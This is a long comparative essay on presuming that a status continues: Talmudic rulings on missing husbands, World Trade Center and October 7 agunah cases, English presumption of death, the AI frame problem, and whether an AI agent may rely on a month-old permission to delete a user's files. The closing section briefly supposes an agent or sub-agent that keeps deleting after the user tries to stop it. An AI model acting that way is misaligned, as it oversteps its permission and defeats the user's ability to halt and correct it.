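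Hadran's *Yevamot 121* gives several examples of such survivals. A man fishing in the Jordan entered a cave, lost sight of its opening after sunset and came home the next day to find his family mourning him. Rabban Gamliel saw Rabbi Akiva's ship break up, but Akiva reached land on a plank. Akiva later saw Rabbi Meir's ship sink, and the waves carried Meir ashore.

Rav Sheila, a Babylonian rabbi, allowed a woman to remarry after her husband disappeared in a lake called Samkei. Another rabbi, Rav, wanted to excommunicate Rav Sheila, but Samuel persuaded Rav to ask for an explanation first. Rav Sheila admitted that one could not see all the lake's shores, but he had thought the water was still enough to treat the lake as enclosed. He had overlooked the waves, which could have carried the man out of sight.

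Most people lost in such water die, and a majority normally defeats a prior status. Tosafot explain that a minority commonly survives, and that the rabbis were strict because the wife might otherwise commit adultery. If she has already remarried, she may stay with her new husband. Rav Ashi wanted to let a Torah scholar's wife remarry, because people would have heard if her husband had survived, but the Gemara rejects this unless she has already remarried.

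The rabbis are much more lenient about who may testify that a man has died. They accept a single witness, who may be a woman, a relative or even the wife herself. They also accept hearsay, though Sefaria's *Agunah* notes that it is valid only for freeing a wife. Rashi explains that they want to keep women from being chained. A non-Jew's statement counts if he mentions the death in passing, but not if he has a reason to boast of it, as an official might about an execution.

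Maimonides also justified this leniency on the grounds that people seldom lie about something others can easily discover. If the husband comes home, everyone will know the witness was wrong. The wife also has strong reasons to investigate before remarrying, because if her husband returned, she would have to leave both men and her children by the second would be mamzerim. These reasons support trusting a witness who says he saw the man dead. They offer less support when the witness saw him only go under the water, because an honest witness may not know what happened next.

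### The World Trade Center

These rules became urgent in New York after September 11, 2001. Jachter (2003), in *The Beth Din of America's Handling of the World Trade Center Agunot*, reports that local rabbinical courts received fifteen cases of missing husbands. Ten went to the Beth Din of America, a court affiliated with the main American Modern Orthodox organizations. Its judges permitted the women to remarry after consulting senior authorities in Israel, including Ovadia Yosef, a former Sephardic chief rabbi, and Zalman Nechemia Goldberg.

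According to Prager's *For Some Jews, ‘Missing’ Is Not ‘Presumed Dead’*, the investigation centered on whether each man had been in the towers that morning and, if so, whether he could have got out. The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46 and cut off every exit from the 92nd floor up. The court knew of no survivors from those floors. It knew of ten from the 78th floor or above in the south tower, all of whom had been standing near one stairwell.

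One man called his wife at 8:20 from his office above the 92nd floor of the north tower, and nobody heard from him again. Goldberg relied on the prior-status presumption to place him there when the first plane struck 26 minutes later, since nothing suggested that he had left. This presumption about his location became part of the proof that he was dead. The argument would not have worked for someone in the south tower, because many people left it after the north tower was hit.

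Mendel Senderovic, a rabbi in Milwaukee, objected that a court will not free a wife on the basis of a majority alone, and a majority is stronger than a presumption. He cited Isaac Elchanan Spector, who had relied on the two together but not on a presumption alone. Senderovic found the necessary majority in the fact that most survivors would have contacted their families. His objection is persuasive because Goldberg's argument uses a default rule as evidence, although a man who has just arrived at his desk is likely to still be there 26 minutes later.

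The court also used a behavioral presumption, as Jachter describes. It had no direct evidence that one missing man had reached work, so its administrator, Yonah Reiss, examined transit and elevator records from the previous weeks and concluded that the man had probably entered his office a few minutes before the attack. A precedent was the Taz's ruling that a cook who cannot remember salting her meat may assume that she followed her habit. Laboratories later identified the man's remains by DNA, which confirmed the inference.

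For other men, the court had remains or belongings to identify. Traditionally, a mark is enough to identify someone if fewer than one person in a thousand shares it. Goldberg considered DNA conclusive because the risk of a false match was far lower than that. Others accepted it only alongside further evidence. In one case, searchers found a man's trousers with his wallet in a pocket. Jachter explains that courts traditionally hesitate to identify someone by his clothing because he may have lent it, but the judges thought it unlikely that anyone would lend his business trousers on a workday.

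### Two majorities

Where there were no remains, the judges also had to explain why the towers were unlike water without visible shores. One argument relies on two majorities. Chaim of Volozhin first used it in the case of a man who fell from a bridge onto ice and then into water. Most people do not survive such a fall, and most people lost in such water drown. In New York, most of the people on the upper floors died, and rescuers would have found most of the survivors.

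Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people in a man's position died and that relatives or rescuers would soon hear from 95 of the 100 survivors. Five survivors would still be missing, along with the 900 dead. The chance that a man who is still missing is alive would therefore fall from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

The case of the drowned scholar seems to count against this argument. Most men in his situation drown, and people would usually have heard if he had survived, yet the Gemara still forbids his wife to remarry. Spector replied that the two majorities about the man on the ice arise at almost the same time, while the second majority about the scholar arises only as the silence continues. This distinction preserves the Gemara's ruling, but it makes less sense as a point about evidence, since silence becomes more informative as a survivor has more time to write.

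In the early nineteenth century, Moses Sofer relied on the argument that a survivor would have been heard from, since post offices and newspapers made it harder to remain unknown. Judges treat this argument only as a supporting consideration, because on its own it would practically abolish the Gemara's rule. It also holds only if the husband wanted to be found, so judges first ask whether the couple were on good terms.

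Eliezer of Verdun, a medieval rabbi, argued that the Gemara forbids the wife to remarry but does not say the ban is permanent. He allowed a woman to remarry after her husband had been lost at sea for four years. Karo rejected the argument as baseless, but later judges have used it alongside other grounds. Yosef advised the New York court to wait one year.

### Rulings since October 2023

After Hamas took about 250 hostages from Israel into Gaza on October 7, 2023, the Israeli Health Ministry formed a panel of three medical experts to examine what had happened to them. According to The Jewish Press (2023), the panel used video and other data to determine that several had died, although their bodies were still in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army's chief rabbi and the Chief Rabbinate could then declare the dead hostages' wives widows. As in the World Trade Center cases, the rabbis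 could rely on expert findings without seeing a body.

Ynetnews' *Rabbinical panel to address agunot cases amid war* describes a special court that Chief Rabbi David Lau set up for wives of the missing. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef headed a similar court after the 1973 Yom Kippur War that dealt with nearly a thousand cases. Some ultra-Orthodox leaders criticized him for accepting circumstantial evidence.

A husband can also prevent the problem by authorizing a get before he goes to war. Rabbis of the Talmud believed that King David's soldiers did so. A standing Israeli army order, quoted in the Jerusalem Post, entitles any married soldier to arrange this. In the minutes of a Knesset committee from November 2024, an officer of the military rabbinate estimated that many dozens of soldiers had asked about it during the war and fewer than 20 had signed. The army does not advertise the option for fear of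 harming morale. The committee's acting chair replied that soldiers already give fingerprints and dental records for the same grim purpose.

### The seven-year rule

English common law adopted a fixed period of seven years. A court presumes that a person is dead if nobody has heard from him in that time, including people who would likely have done so, and someone has made suitable inquiries. The period has precedents in seventeenth-century statutes on bigamy and on leases that lasted for someone's lifetime.

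In *Nepean v Doe d. Knight* (1837), a man claimed land he was entitled to after the death of Matthew Knight, who had gone to America and not been heard from for many years. The claimant had to sue within twenty years of Knight's death, and his claim would have been in time if the law had presumed that Knight died at the end of the seven years of silence. The court ruled against him, holding that the presumption establishes only that a person is dead by then, and that anyone who needs a particular date must prove it. It added that the last day of the seven years is the least likely date, since death is presumed because a living man would have been heard from earlier.

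In *Chard v Chard* (1956), the court did not apply the seven-year presumption of death. A man had remarried in 1933, sixteen years after anyone had last heard of his first wife. She had reasons to avoid him and his family, so their not hearing from her was weak evidence that she had died. She would have been only in her forties when he remarried, so the court inferred that she was still alive then and declared the second marriage void. The rabbinical judges in New York asked whether couples were on good terms because a missing spouse's silence proves less if they were not.

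The Presumption of Death Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, lets a court declare a missing person dead if it is satisfied that he has died or that he has not been known to be alive for at least seven years. The declaration must give a date of death, and if the seven years are the only ground, the date must be the end of that period. A man last known to be alive on March 10, 2015 would be declared to have died at the end of March 10, 2022.

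That is the date the judges in *Nepean* considered least likely. The Act uses it anyway, because heirs, insurers and a surviving spouse need a single shared date. Suppose the missing man's uncle died in 2018 and left him money. Under the Act, the missing man is treated as having outlived his uncle, so the money belongs to his estate. Under the older rule, his heirs would have had to prove that he was alive when his uncle died.

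New York generally presumes a missing person dead after three years, but the City of New York arranged for many families of World Trade Center victims to receive death certificates within a week or two of applying. A rabbinical court does not treat such a certificate as sufficient. The Jewish Press explains that the court must investigate the facts itself.

The two systems also treat mistakes differently. If a person declared dead under the 2013 Act turns out to be alive, a court can revoke the declaration, but this does not revive the marriage it ended, and a spouse who has remarried stays married to the new partner. In Jewish law, no court can end a marriage by declaring the husband dead, so if he returned after his wife had remarried, she would have been living in adultery. A fixed seven-year period would therefore expose her to the harm the rabbis were trying to prevent.

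## How AI programs represent what stays the same

AI researchers needed a rule about what stays the same when they tried to make programs plan by logical deduction. A programmer writes down what each action does, and the program works out what will be true after a series of actions. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that the program must also work out what each action does not change. Researchers call this the frame problem.

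The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a program with two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Someone paints a red object in the house blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect the object to still be blue. But the program can prove only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its color.

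The programmer can add a rule that moving an object does not change its color, and another that painting it does not change its position. The number of these rules, called frame axioms, grows quickly because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A program with 100 actions and 500 properties could need nearly 50,000 of them.

### The law of inertia

A single default, the common-sense law of inertia, could replace all these axioms. Under this law, whatever was true stays true unless there is evidence of a change. Vo and Foo (2011) state it in *Reasoning about Action* for "fluents," the field's word for anything whose value can vary over time, such as an object's color or position.

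McCarthy's version of the law can be written in symbols:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))

T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and RESULT(e, s) is the situation after event e. AB(f, e, s) means that event e is abnormal for fact f in situation s, meaning that it stops f from being true. The formula therefore means that a true fact stays true after any event that is not abnormal for it. To use the formula, a program must establish that the event is not abnormal, so McCarthy added circumscription, a method for assuming as few abnormalities as possible.

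Ordinary logic cannot express such an assumption, because a default has to give way to new information, and in ordinary logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. For example, a student who usually meets her adviser on Thursdays expects to meet him this Thursday too, until she hears that he will be out of town. Logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn this way are called nonmonotonic.

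The law of inertia resembles chazaka in that both hold until someone shows a change, but this comparison is a modern interpretation. Gabbay and Koppel model Jewish law with states and actions, much as AI researchers model the world, and call the continuation of the last known status a default rule. However, they never mention the frame problem or the law of inertia.

Their model also differs from the law of inertia in that it carries forward rulings rather than facts about the world. If a rabbi rules that assembling a cupboard from a kit counts as work forbidden on the Sabbath, that ruling stays in force in every later state, and rabbis can only add to the existing rulings. Under the law of inertia, a program drops a fact when new information shows that it has changed.

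### The gun that unloads itself

In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the law of inertia on a story with an obvious ending. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person with it. This became known as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked. The program has four premises:

- The person is alive at the start.
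- Loading the gun makes it loaded.
- Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills him, which makes the shot abnormal for his being alive.
- Facts persist through any event that is not abnormal for them.

The program should assume as few abnormalities as possible, but it must assume at least one. The gun is loaded before the wait. If it is still loaded afterward, the shot kills the person. If it isn't, the wait must have unloaded it. Either way, there is only one abnormality.

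| | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | The shot ends his life | The wait unloads the gun |

Reasoning forward in time, we assume the gun stays loaded during the wait and reach the expected conclusion that the shot kills the person. But we can also reason backward, starting from the assumption that the person is still alive after the shot. The gun then cannot have been loaded when it was fired, so we get the unwanted result that it became unloaded during the wait.

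Under circumscription, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every story with a minimal set of abnormalities. The program therefore cannot conclude that the person dies, only that he is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other nonmonotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to develop.

They observed that the expected story is the one in which the abnormality comes as late as possible. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence*, published the same year, turned this observation into a formal rule. The rule compares two stories at the first moment when their changes differ, and rejects a story that has an extra change at that moment. The two gun stories first differ during the wait, when only the unwanted story has a change, so the rule rejects that story and keeps the expected one.

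The timing of the changes matters more than their number. In Kautz's version, firing the gun also empties it, so the expected story has two changes, the death and the emptying of the gun, while the unwanted story has only one. A program that picked the story with the fewest changes would choose the wrong one.

Kautz explained that putting earlier facts first often works because causes come before their effects. A loaded gun can cause a death, so the program should determine whether the gun is loaded before it determines whether the person survives. In his argument about the get, Shimon Shkop similarly settles whether the husband is alive before he turns to the wife's status.

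Hanks and McDermott were more pessimistic about what this meant for logic. In their view, a researcher could write the preference for late changes into a more elaborate form of circumscription, but would need separate grounds for choosing that preference. The logic would then only record a theory of reasoning that the researcher had found by other means. Commentators on chazaka similarly needed separate grounds when the presumptions about physical and legal status conflicted, since the general rule that a status continues did not settle which one to follow.

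### The stolen car

Kautz also described a case in which his rule fails. He parks his car in the morning and later, from his office, infers that it is still in the parking lot. Then he learns that it is gone. His rule postpones changes for as long as possible, so it places the theft just before he found out. Kautz called this inference unreasonable, since someone could have stolen the car five minutes after he parked it.

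Suppose a man parked his car at 9 a.m. and found it missing at 5 p.m., and that the theft was equally likely at any time in between. The chance that the car was still there is five in eight (about 63 percent) at noon and one in eight (about 13 percent) at 4 p.m. Under Kautz's rule, the car was still there at both times. If the man's insurance had expired at noon, the rule would always place the theft after noon, although the chance that it happened earlier is three in eight.

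Shammai's ruling that a woman is impure only from the moment she finds blood also places a change as late as possible. But his ruling is about how to treat the food she has touched, and Rava could defend it by its effects on marriage. Kautz's program is supposed to infer what happened to the car, so practical effects would not justify its answer. The judges in *Nepean* objected similarly to dating a missing man's death to the last day of the seven years.

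The two problems also require conflicting kinds of reasoning. Hudson Turner's 1997 solution to the Yale shooting problem, which Vo and Foo discuss, prevents the program from reasoning backward in time. The program can infer a death from a loaded gun and a shot, but it cannot assume that the person survived and infer that the gun was unloaded. The owner of the missing car, however, has to reason backward from the empty parking space to an earlier event, and so does anyone who sees the person in the shooting story alive after the shot. Vo and Foo found it unclear how Turner's approach would handle such surprises.

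Kautz concluded that a program needs a richer theory of causes, because the order of events is not enough. The accepted ruling about the notched knife also depends on a cause, since it permits the meat only if a bone broken after the slaughter could have made the notch. For the car, a witness who saw a tow truck in the lot at 2 p.m. would be more useful than any general preference for assuming that changes happen early or late.

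### Listing every cause of change

Raymond Reiter's solution to the frame problem, published in 1991, does without a default. The programmer lists everything that can make a fact true and everything that can make it false, and combines the two lists in one rule, called a successor-state axiom. After an action, the fact is true in either of two cases:

- The action made it true.
- It was already true and the action did not make it false.

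Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of a broken object. A fragile object breaks if a robot drops it, and any object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it. A broken object stays broken until a robot repairs it. In slightly simplified symbols, where do(a, s) is the situation after action a:

Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x, s)) ∨ (a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

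Suppose a robot drops a fragile vase, opens a door and then repairs the vase. After the drop, the vase is broken because the first condition is true. After the robot opens the door, the vase is still broken under the third condition, because it was already broken and opening a door does not repair it. After the repair, none of the conditions is true, so the vase is no longer broken. The programmer does not need a separate rule for how opening doors affects vases. The program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need 500 axioms of this form, one for each property.

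This method also gives the right answer for the gun. If loading the gun makes it loaded, and only firing or unloading can make it unloaded, then it is still loaded after the wait and the shot kills the person. The unwanted story contradicts the axiom, so the program does not have to choose between the two.

The result depends on the programmer having listed every cause of change. If one is missing, the program can go wrong, as in the case of the stolen car. If the program is given the premise that nothing happened all day except waiting, it can prove that the car is still in the lot, and the empty space then contradicts its premises. If its premises instead allow that a thief or a tow truck could have taken the car, but leave open what happened that day, it can infer that one of the listed causes removed the car, but not when.

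Indirect effects can also make the list incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard and so also moves a spoon resting in the cup. A programmer who listed only the ways of moving spoons directly would have missed this one. Bacchus and colleagues exclude such complications from their theory, but note that other researchers have extended the method to cover some of them.

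Simple versions of the method also assume that actions succeed. A driver about to start a car thinks about the key and does not check whether something is blocking the tailpipe. No one could list everything that might stop the car from starting, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem. Vo and Foo argue that here too a program needs a default assumption that an action has its usual effects unless there is a known reason why it will not.

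Chazaka requires far less knowledge than a successor-state axiom. A priest who knew every event that had affected the mikveh since its last measurement could use such an axiom to work out whether it was still full. Without that knowledge, he relies on the presumption.

### When to stop reconsidering

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have more or less solved the technical frame problem, but philosophers took up a wider version of it. A robot with a great many beliefs cannot review all of them each time it moves. McDermott called the usual solution the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the beliefs that its action directly affects and leaves the rest alone. In the cupboard example, it would update the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard but would not check whether there was a spoon.

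The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how the robot could know that it had reconsidered enough. He compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking." The robot could consider only what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but the newly exposed shelf matters more when the robot is cleaning the cupboard.

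The Gemara limits the worry about a weasel by requiring a new search only if someone saw it take leaven. This limit works for people because anyone who saw the weasel do so would understand why it mattered. A program would first have to recognize that a weasel can affect whether a house is free of leaven.

Fodor also challenged the claim that most things stay the same when something happens. He invented a property, being a "fridgeon", which every particle in the universe has whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator off therefore changes a property of every particle at once. The example shows that the law of inertia is reasonable only for a suitable choice of properties.

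Jewish law mostly supplies the properties, such as pure and impure or married and single. But the choice of property can still decide a case, such as the dispute between Rashi and other authorities over an animal whose slaughter may have been faulty. If the animal's earlier status was simply "forbidden," that status can continue after its death, which fits Rashi's view. His opponents' view fits a status of "forbidden because it is alive," which ended when the animal died.

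### Facts that become less certain with time

Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Under the law of inertia, a program would still conclude that it was loaded. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves his newspaper on a train. He can predict that it will probably be gone the next time he rides that train, although he cannot predict who will remove it or when. A program that keeps every fact until it can identify a cause of change would expect the newspaper to still be there.

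Instead of assuming by default that every fact stays true, an AI program can use separate rules for different kinds of fact. Each rule has a survivor function, which gives the probability that the fact is still true after a certain time. In one common form, the probability after time t is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of change. For example, a truck waiting at a factory dock might become 5 percent less likely to be there every 15 minutes. An hour after it arrives, the probability that it is still there is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, or about 81 percent.

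The method also handles an uncertain arrival time. To be at the dock at 3 p.m., the truck must have arrived earlier and not left since. Suppose it was equally likely to arrive at 1 p.m. or 2 p.m. The chance that it is still there at 3 is about 66 percent if it came at 1 and about 81 percent if it came at 2, so the overall chance is the average, about 74 percent.

The rate can make a large difference over longer periods. The table gives the probability that a fact is still true if nobody has checked it, for two invented rates.

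| Days since the last check | Rate of 0.02 a day | Rate of 0.001 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 87% | 99% |
| 30 | 55% | 97% |
| 90 | 17% | 91% |
| 365 | Less than 0.1% | 69% |

At the higher rate, the fact is more likely false than true after about 35 days. Chazaka normally has no such point, so a pool that was full when measured would still count as full two months later if nobody had found it short. Some rabbis did consider elapsed time, though they did not use a rate. For example, Rabbi Yehuda was concerned that an absent husband might die, and Tosafot limited this concern to long absences. The lack of a time limit is easier to defend if the presumption is a rule about how to act than if it is evidence that the pool is full, because such evidence should weaken as time passes.

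Decay also gives a different answer about the stolen car. If the rate of change is constant, a change discovered after the fact is slightly more likely to have happened early in the period than late, so a program that always chooses the latest possible date chooses the least likely one. For example, if a fact with a rate of 0.02 a day was true on day 0 and false on day 30, and could change only once, the chance that it changed in the first 15 days is about 57 percent.

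Dean and Kanazawa designed their system to learn these rates by recording how long facts last. If four earlier trucks waited 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes, two were still there after 25 minutes, so the system would give a new truck a 50 percent chance of waiting that long. A sudden drop in the number of trucks still waiting can be a sign of a cause the system has missed. An announcement that the factory closes in 15 minutes might send several drivers away at once, while an offer of free coffee and doughnuts might keep them longer.

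A constant rate does not suit every fact. It gives a truck that has waited three hours the same chance of staying another 15 minutes as one that has just arrived. It would be a poor model of an absent husband's survival over many years, since the risk of death rises with age. Dean and Kanazawa also allowed survivor functions made of straight segments, which can fall faster at some times than at others. They acknowledged that a program can count the same cause twice if it applies both a general rate of departure and a specific event, such as the factory closing. In the same year, *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) described a model that represents both causes and persistence in a network of probabilities.

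A program can use a survivor function to decide how long to rely on a fact before checking it again. In the earlier calculation, checking was worthwhile once the chance of error exceeded 2 percent. The chance of error reaches that level after about one day for a fact that changes at a rate of 0.02 a day, and after about 20 days for one that changes at a rate of 0.001 a day.

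## Whether an AI agent should presume a permission still holds

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, email or a browser. Users often give an agent a standing permission so that it can take later actions without asking again. The permission was valid on a known date, but the agent has to act on a later one, like a person using a mikveh that was measured last month.

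Suppose a user has an agent that looks after her online storage. On March 1 she tells it that it can delete old files when space runs low. On March 31 space runs low, and the agent finds a folder of her drafts from 2023 that nobody has opened for two years. Three things are in doubt:

- Withdrawal: she may have cancelled the permission since March 1.
- Changed circumstances: she may have cancelled nothing, but something may have happened that would make her object, such as a lawsuit that obliges her to keep her papers.
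- Scope: by "old files" she may never have meant her own drafts.

Withdrawal and changed circumstances raise questions about continuing status, because a permission existed and may have ended. Scope is different because, if the permission never covered the folder, there is no earlier permission to presume still holds, as with the pool that nobody had ever measured. The only earlier status is that the agent had no right to delete the drafts.

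### Withdrawal and notice

American law has rules for cases where it is unclear whether a human agent's permission still holds. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, sets them out. It defines agency as a relationship between persons, so the rules do not directly govern software.

Under section 3.10, a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) can revoke the agent's authority even if she had agreed not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A principal who changes her mind therefore has to give notice, as Rabban Gamliel's reform required of a husband who had sent a get.

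The two systems differ when the principal dies. Under section 3.07, an individual's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. In Jewish law, a husband's death ends the authority of everyone carrying his get, whether or not they know of it. *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence*, in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics, reproduces the passage that gives the reason (Gittin 29b). Rav Ashi had said that if the first agent in a chain dies, the later ones lose their authority. His son, Mar bar Rav Ashi, dismissed this as a view from his father's youth and said that all the agents draw their authority from the husband. An agent who reasonably presumes that the husband is alive may therefore deliver a void get.

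AI agents can also form chains by starting other agents to do part of a job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, required an agent that delegates work to keep every sub-agent within the same limits. It also required sub-agents to respect later changes, including orders to stop. Without such a rule, a user who cancelled on March 20 might stop the main agent while a sub-agent it had started on March 19 went on deleting.

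Online services can also enforce a withdrawal of permission that never reaches the agent. A program that works with someone's account usually holds an access token instead of her password. The token is a string of characters that the service issues when she approves the program, and the program sends it with each request. Many tokens expire within hours, and she can usually revoke the program's access from her account settings, after which the service refuses its requests.

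A valid token is still weak evidence that she agrees. Many services also issue a refresh token, which lets the program obtain new access tokens without asking her. On March 31 the agent could hold a ten-minute-old token that rests entirely on what she said on March 1. Revocation can also be slow to take effect, because some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. If she revokes a 60-minute token after 20 minutes, it may work for another 40.

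Agency law has a similar gap. Under section 3.11, an agent who has lost his actual authority may keep apparent authority as long as outsiders can reasonably believe he still has actual authority. This protects the outsiders, but under section 8.09 the agent still has a duty to the principal to act only within his actual authority.

### Circumstances that end a permission

A permission can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when something happens from which he "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer assent. Because the test is what he should conclude, an agent who fails to notice something obvious also loses his authority. Section 2.01 adds that the agent's belief in his authority must be reasonable when he acts, so a belief that was reasonable on March 1 is not enough for a later act.

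How much the agent should check before deleting drafts from the folder depends on what it can see. If it can read only the storage account, it might notice that the user shared the drafts with a colleague last week. If it can also read her email, there may be a lawyer's request to preserve documents among thousands of messages. Rereading them all before each deletion would be unreasonable, but ignoring a message the agent handled that morning would be hard to excuse. Fodor's question about when a robot has reconsidered enough has no general answer here either.

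OpenAI published an updated *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026, and one of its examples concerns a standing permission. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes a model that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking but must stop in a case involving the bank details. Altered bank details are a familiar sign of invoice fraud, and a user who approves routine payments has probably not agreed to send money to a new account.

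The Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics cites a passage (Gittin 29b) in which a man sends his wife a get and tells the agent not to deliver it for thirty days. The agent is then unable to finish the errand. Rava tells him to give his instructions to the court, which will appoint another agent when the thirty days are up. The other rabbis object that the husband may have made peace with his wife in the meantime.

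They cite an earlier discussion of a husband who says that his get is valid if he does not return within twelve months. There too someone had asked whether he might have come back and reconciled with his wife. The answer was that he had declared in advance that she was to be believed if she said he had not come. Rava had no such declaration and was embarrassed. He then learned that the woman was only betrothed, and argued that a concern about married couples need not extend to her. Betrothed couples did not yet live together, so an unseen reconciliation was less likely.

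The rabbis in the passage ask what could have happened during the thirty days and who would be believed about it. None of them treats thirty days as too long in itself. When he gave the get, the husband could settle who would be believed. A user could likewise say on March 1 how long her permission lasts and which events should end it.

An agent's mandate may continue even after the principal privately loses interest. In one Mishnah, a group loses its Passover lamb and sends a member to find and slaughter it. While he is away, the others give up on his return and slaughter another animal. He has no way of knowing this. If he slaughtered the lost lamb first, it counts for all of them and they eat it with him.

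### What the permission covered

Section 2.02, quoted in a teaching text on Open Casebook, authorizes an agent to take actions that the principal mentioned or implied, and actions necessary or incidental to her objectives. If the agent knows what she meant by her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must interpret them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context.

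The user wanted to free space, which is a reason to delete a large unused folder. But people often keep drafts they never open, and a reasonable assistant might take "old files" to mean downloads and duplicates. This doubt would be the same however recently she gave the permission.

Rabbis disagreed about how exactly an agent must follow instructions. In one case, a husband tells his agent to collect an object from his wife and then give her the get (bill of divorce), but the agent gives her the get first. Rabbi Yochanan considers the divorce invalid and Resh Lakish considers it valid (Gittin 29a). Rabbi Yochanan compares the agent to one who was told to divorce her only in the house but did so in the upper story. The law tolerates some variation for teruma, the portion of produce given to priests. An agent who separates one part in forty or one in sixty, more or less than the owner intended,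 has still acted validly. If the agent separates too much, the owner loses some produce, whereas a mistaken divorce can lead to adultery.

A 2025 example from OpenAI closely resembles the folder case. A user asks the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters she does not read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved answer, the model offers to show her a list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails so that she can recover them. These precautions guard against misunderstanding her and against errors she cannot undo. They do not address whether she still agrees, since she made the request only seconds earlier.

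### What developers require

The 2025 *Model Spec* told models to act only within a scope the user and the model both understood. The scope had to cover which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggested recording it in a form with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. Every scope also needed a "shutdown timer." When it expired, the model would stop acting until the user confirmed a new scope. Under that rule, the permission of March 1 would have been incomplete because the user set no end date.

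For ordinary conversation, OpenAI adopted a default closer to chazaka. A model that could not tell whether a user had changed the subject was to lean toward assuming that the earlier context still applied, taking into account the time between messages. A user can correct a mistake about the topic in one sentence, so OpenAI could presume continuity more readily there than for deletions.

Much of this approach survives in the October 2026 version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Clubic reports that a model must still agree on limits before booking a business trip, such as a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish, and may not exceed them even for the user's benefit.

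According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new text has clearer guidance on authorization and an explicit section on supporting human oversight and correction. Controlling side effects used to be a root-level rule, which no user could override. It is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly tell the model to take fewer precautions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

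Anthropic lists being "broadly safe" first among the qualities it wants its Claude models to have, meaning that they do not undermine appropriate human ways of overseeing AI. An agent that kept deleting after its user tried to stop it would fail this standard, however good its reasons for thinking the permission still held.

Products enforce some limits directly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen location and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside, unless the user has written a rule allowing it or has switched to Full Access mode. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, is stricter. According to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), the user approves each purchase with a security check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, and the system then creates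 a payment token. The question of whether a permission still holds would arise only if users could delegate purchases within spending limits, product categories or set periods, which later versions may allow.

### Thirty days later, in numbers

Suppose permissions to delete files end at a rate of 2 percent a day, counting both withdrawals that the agent has not heard of and changes that would make the user object. A permission then has a 55 percent chance of still holding after 30 days. This rate is invented, but a company could estimate the real one by asking users again after a month and recording how many still agree.

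The cost-of-checking test then compares the harm of asking with the expected harm of acting. Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful permanent deletion does 50. Deleting the folder without asking has an expected harm of 22.5 units (0.45 times 50), so the agent should ask. At the slower rate of 0.001 a day, the chance that the permission has ended is only about 3 percent, but the expected harm of about 1.5 units is more than the harm of interrupting, so the agent should still ask.

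A third choice is to move the folder to a trash from which the user can restore it. If restoring a folder counts as a loss of 1 unit, the results for 100 users in this position are as follows.

| What the agent does | Interruptions | Wrongful permanent deletions | Folders to restore | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder | 0 | 45 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Asks first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
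| Moves it to the trash | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Moving files to the trash is the easiest safeguard here, but it works only if users notice a mistake in time. Some services empty the trash automatically after a month or so, and the files are then permanently deleted. Files in the trash may also still take up space, in which case the agent has not freed the space it was meant to free.

These figures don't account for doubt about what the permission originally covered. If there is a one in five chance that "old files" never included the drafts, deleting them would carry an expected harm of 10 units even if the user gave permission a minute ago. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the deletion is authorized falls to 44 percent (0.55 times 0.8). The agent can resolve both doubts by asking the user one question.

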